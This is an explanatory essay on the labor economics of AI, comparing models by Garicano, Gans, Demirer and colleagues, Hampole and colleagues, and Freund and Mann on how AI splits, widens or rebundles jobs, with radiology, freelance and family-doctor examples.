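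In a July 2026 talk, summarized in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano gave three reasons why tasks stay bundled in one job. The tasks may have to be coordinated, one task may produce knowledge that another needs, or an employer may be able to judge only the combined result. His main example was radiology. Radiologists are among the best-paid specialists and their hiring is at a record high, although Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, warned in 2016 that AI would displace them. Besides reading scans, they talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases.

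In Anthropic's data, Claude had high success rates on radiologists' two most time-consuming tasks, interpreting images and writing reports, which makes the radiology example more striking. A profession can evidently thrive after AI becomes useful for its core work. But licensing rules and growing demand for scans may have protected radiologists as much as the bundle did, and it is easy to call a bundle strong after the job has survived. According to Markus' Academy's summary, good research on which bundles will last is lacking.

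Garicano considers unbundling a greater threat to workers than automation itself. If coordination becomes easy enough, AI can do most of a job and leave only tasks that many people could do. The inventory clerks' pay fell for much the same reason.

### How jobs form, split and widen

Easy tasks stay in expert jobs because handing them over creates extra work. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models job boundaries as a balance between two kinds of waste. An employer pays an expert's wage for easy tasks if the expert does them, but anyone else who does them has to reconstruct what the expert already knew.

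Suppose a doctor who costs $120 an hour spends ten minutes on a form, at a cost of $20. An assistant who costs $30 an hour could fill it in for $5, but she would first have to spend half an hour reading the patient's chart. Her total would also be $20, so the clinic would save nothing by giving her the form. If AI summarizes the chart and cuts her reading to five minutes, the total falls to $7.50. The clinic should now give her the form, even though AI hasn't automated any of it. Gans shows that AI can change job boundaries just by making context easier to pass on.

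When a machine takes over a task, the job tends to split if the machine has a standard interface, so that anyone can continue the work from that point. The job can widen if running the machine takes knowledge that only the current worker has.

In this model, a job's pay depends on its most expert task, as long as the going rate for expertise stays the same, so losing easy tasks doesn't raise pay by itself. Autor and Thompson expect losing easy tasks to raise pay because the worker gets more hard work done. No study seems to have tested these predictions against each other for workers who hand peripheral tasks to AI.

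Gans also finds that protecting a bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating a less expert one. Something similar happened at the Wisconsin health system mentioned earlier, where doctors kept their jobs but most of the human virtual scribes' work went to AI.

### Why AI may take a step that people do better

A task's place in the workflow can also determine who does it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does several of these steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, she can check only the last one.

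Suppose she needs 20 minutes to check anything AI produces, and AI has to start again when it fails. AI gets the report right 90% of the time, so she spends an average of about 22 minutes checking drafts of each report (20/0.9). It gets the analysis right 80% of the time, so checking it would take 25 minutes on average (20/0.8), but she can do the analysis herself in 15. Considering the analysis on its own, she should do it herself. If AI drafts only the report, the two steps take her about 37 minutes.

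If AI does both steps and she checks only the finished report, she spends an average of 28 minutes (20 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8)). It is now better to give AI the analysis too, even though she is better at it, because doing it herself would break the chain.

With these numbers, the analysis goes to AI once its success rate on that step passes about 60%. An improvement from 40% to 55% therefore doesn't change who does the work, but one from 55% to 65% moves the whole step to AI. Demirer and colleagues think this may be why better AI can have little effect on productivity for a while and then a large one.

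The example assumes that a report is equally easy to check whoever did the analysis, which will often be false in professional work. A data scientist who did the analysis knows which figures to expect, while one who didn't may have to reopen the data to tell whether a chart is wrong. Longer chains make sense only where mistakes show up in the final product.

Demirer and colleagues compared their predictions with records of Claude use, linked to descriptions of business processes and to task sequences generated by a language model. AI use clustered in consecutive steps more than expected by chance. Among similar steps, those next to steps done by AI were more likely to be done by AI themselves. AI use was lower in workflows where the steps suited to it were scattered. These results fit the theory but don't prove it, since a company that uses AI for one step may just be more willing to use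 it for the next.

Chaining could make jobs broader or narrower. AI removes some of the skills a broad job requires, which makes broad jobs cheaper to fill, but it can also make work easier to pass between people.

### Who gains within the same job

AI tends to eliminate fewer jobs when its effects are concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose two jobs each consist of five equally long tasks, and AI can do a fifth of the work in each job. In the first job, it does all of one task, such as filing expense reports, and the worker can spend the time saved on the other four. In the second, it does a fifth of every task, so the worker has no unaffected task to concentrate on.

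Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured both effects in American firms from 2010 to 2023. They identified firms' uses of AI from the résumés of the employees who built it, and matched those uses to each occupation's tasks. An occupation's share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years when its average exposure was one standard deviation higher, and rose by about 7.5% when its exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated.

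Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, so Hampole and colleagues used the fact that some firms had long recruited from universities that later produced many AI specialists, which made AI cheaper for those firms to adopt. They found only modest effects on total employment, because firms that used AI grew and hired more people. The data mostly predate generative AI, which may affect more of a job's tasks at once.

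Peripheral work is often concentrated in a few tasks, so handing it over should usually be fairly safe for employment. Handing over core work should usually be fairly safe too if it is concentrated in one task and the rest of the job is worth doing.

Automating a task can also affect people in the same job differently. Suppose two lawyers each need three hours for a case. The first spends one hour on the documents and two with the client, and the second spends two hours on the documents and one with the client. When software takes over the documents, the first lawyer needs two hours per case and the second needs only one, so the second can handle twice as many cases in the same time.

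In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) build a model of the whole workforce on this idea. They use a long-running American survey of people's jobs and pay to estimate how workers' skills vary across 38 kinds of task. For instance, if someone has worked as a software engineer and as an economist, they can estimate how well she codes from her pay as an engineer, which helps them estimate how well she writes. Few jobs depend on a single skill, and one kind of task takes more than half the time in only 2% of occupations.

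They then projected what would happen if language models automated information processing. In the most exposed office jobs, people who had specialized in that work would leave and earn less. Colleagues who were good with customers or at coordinating would stay and earn more. The largest gains would go to newcomers to these jobs whose weak information-processing skills had held them back.

In the expertise model, such newcomers push pay down. The 2025 version of Freund and Mann's projections leaves out this effect because it holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, which probably makes the gains look too large. Freund and Mann have since developed a version that models the whole economy and lets prices adjust.

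### Early signs of new bundles

Job advertisements offer some evidence that employers are combining tasks differently. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) studied posts on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Posts that involved AI included slightly more tasks than others. Even among posts of similar size, those involving AI more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI. Fixed-price budgets for AI posts were about 52% higher than for other posts in the same category and month.

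The higher budgets don't show that AI raises a freelancer's pay for the same work. A client who wants AI built into her marketing may be ordering a bigger project or may have more money. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if AI creates valuable freelance work, though the researchers present their findings as descriptive.

Freelancers who sell a single separable product seem to have done worse. Content writing made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled but only 1.3% of Upwork posts in early 2026. In the two years to early 2025, posts for it had fallen more than twice as fast as posts overall. Content writing looks like a weak bundle, because a blog post is easy to separate from the rest of a client's business. But 20 of the 63 categories didn't fit the pattern, either gaining share despite heavy ChatGPT use or losing share despite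 light use.

People are also trying tasks from other occupations. Chin and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI report that found 43.5% of work messages tied to a particular occupation's activities concerned an occupation other than the user's own.

*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job ads, found that employers increasingly ask for technical work together with coordination, documentation and compliance. If the ads reflect real jobs, technical workers may be gaining peripheral tasks. But ads are full of stock phrases about reporting and coordination, and according to the study, its results are not evidence that employers have redesigned jobs.

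### A family doctor without paperwork, and without diagnosis

The table compares the models' predictions for one family doctor in two cases. In the first, AI takes over her notes, billing and order forms. In the second, it takes over diagnosis.

| Model | AI takes the paperwork | AI takes diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Autor and Thompson | Higher pay, and fewer doctors relative to other workers | Lower pay and more people in the job, if the rest needs less expertise |
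| Gans | Same pay, but assistants who did paperwork may lose their jobs | Pay falls to match the hardest remaining task |
| Garicano and colleagues | The doctor keeps the job, since the note depends on what she saw and thought | The job splits if someone else can examine patients and report to the AI |
| Freund and Mann | Doctors who are slow at paperwork but good with patients gain most | Doctors who are good with people gain, and gifted diagnosticians lose |

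Researchers have measured the time saved on paperwork but not the effect on pay. The extra revenue from AI scribes has so far been too small to raise anyone's salary by much. The number of doctors is also unlikely to change quickly in response, because it depends heavily on medical schools and licensing. Scribes saved the most time for slow writers, which fits the last row.

The effects of automating diagnosis are much harder to predict, because nobody has observed a health system that did it. AI already diagnoses simulated patients better than doctors do, but doctors' pay depends on what their remaining work requires. If a doctor must by law approve each diagnosis, and approving it takes as much knowledge as making it, the profession is as hard to enter as before and there is no particular reason for pay to fall. Surgeons would also still operate, which takes years to learn.

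If the law instead let nurses act on the AI's diagnosis, many more people could do most of a family doctor's job. Like the inventory clerk, the doctor would have more colleagues and lower pay. Patients who now wait weeks for an appointment would probably welcome the change more than doctors would.

Handing peripheral tasks to AI could lead to handing over core ones sooner. A doctor diagnoses a patient after taking the history and before writing the orders and the note. If AI does the steps on both sides, a doctor who makes the diagnosis herself has to check the AI's work before and after. By the reasoning of Demirer and colleagues, it could be cheaper to let AI make the diagnosis too, even while she is still somewhat better at it.

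How far this goes depends on how easily she can spot a wrong diagnosis in a finished note. A clinic that doesn't trust her to spot it could require her to record her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, even though this adds a step.
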